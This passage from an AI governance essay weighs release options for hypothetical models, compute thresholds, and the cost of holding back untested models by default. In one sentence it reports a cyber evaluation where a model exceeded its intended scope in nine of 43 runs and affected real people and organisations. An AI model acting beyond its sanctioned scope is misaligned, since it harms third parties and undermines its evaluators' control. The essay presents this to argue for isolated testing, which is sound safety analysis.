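Hosted access is reasonable at 2.3%, because the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights requires stronger evidence, since other people will be able to fine-tune the model and add tools for years. Before publishing them, the developer should have experts fine-tune a copy on hazardous material and repeat the tests. If that copy also falls well short, publication would be reasonable too. The developer should reconsider the decision if new tools become available, if the model gets another round of reasoning training, or if a similar model is found to be dangerous.

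**The coding agent** is under the American compute threshold, but its hacking scores are a reason for harder tests, with active defenders and real software that has unpublished flaws. The tests need to be isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes evaluations of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

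If the coding agent also does well on the harder tests, the developer needs to isolate and monitor it during internal use, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The developer could offer hosted access first to software makers and security teams, who would fix the flaws they found, and then to the public once filters reliably blocked attacks. It should not publish the weights.

An attack through the hosted service would be a reason to tighten these decisions. The developer could loosen them if defenders fix most of the flaws the agent can exploit, or if equally capable models become available to download, which would make restricting this one less useful. Anthropic's policy calls the second kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis and requires approval from the company's board and an oversight trust when that reasoning plays a major role. That caution is justified, because if every developer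 cites the others' models to defend releasing its own, the models can all become more dangerous without anyone having decided to accept the total risk.

### Holding back untested models by default

All three decisions depend on tests, so there must be a default for large models whose tests are unfinished. The precautionary default is to hold them back, because a model trained at a new scale may have abilities that its developer did not expect. This is consistent with Koessler and colleagues' division of labour, because compute would determine only the default and the test results would replace it.

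The cost of holding models back for testing depends mostly on how long the tests take. In the earlier screening example, 40 models were above the threshold and five of them were dangerous. If each model is worth $10 million a week to its users, holding all 40 back for four weeks costs $1.6 billion, of which $1.4 billion comes from delaying harmless models. Tests that detect 80% of dangerous models would find four of the five. If each of those four could do $50 billion in damage and safeguards would prevent it, the delay is worthwhile when each has more than a 0.8% chance of causing that damage. If testing takes six months, the delay costs $10.4 billion and the chance would have to be above 5.2%.

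A delay is therefore easy to defend if it is short, but not if it is open-ended. A legal default would need a deadline for the evaluators, or a developer with a harmless model could wait indefinitely. But if the model could be released automatically once the deadline passed, a developer would benefit from being slow to provide access, so the time limit should start only when the evaluators have what they need.

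Competition adds another drawback to pausing. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. For this reason, the third version of its policy no longer commits it to meeting the strictest standards regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one.

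The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange. Anthropic's argument against voluntary pauses is serious, but it also suits a company that wants to keep selling models. It is weaker against a legal default, which would also hold back domestic competitors. Foreign developers could still continue, however, and with downloadable models only months behind in hacking ability, a long delay at home might achieve little.

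The default makes the most sense for open weights, where a mistake is permanent, and less sense for hosted access, which the developer can expand gradually as results come in. It should allow some internal use, because evaluators have to run a model to test it. If the default applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would delay the video generator and the general assistant but let the developer of the coding agent publish its weights without any tests.
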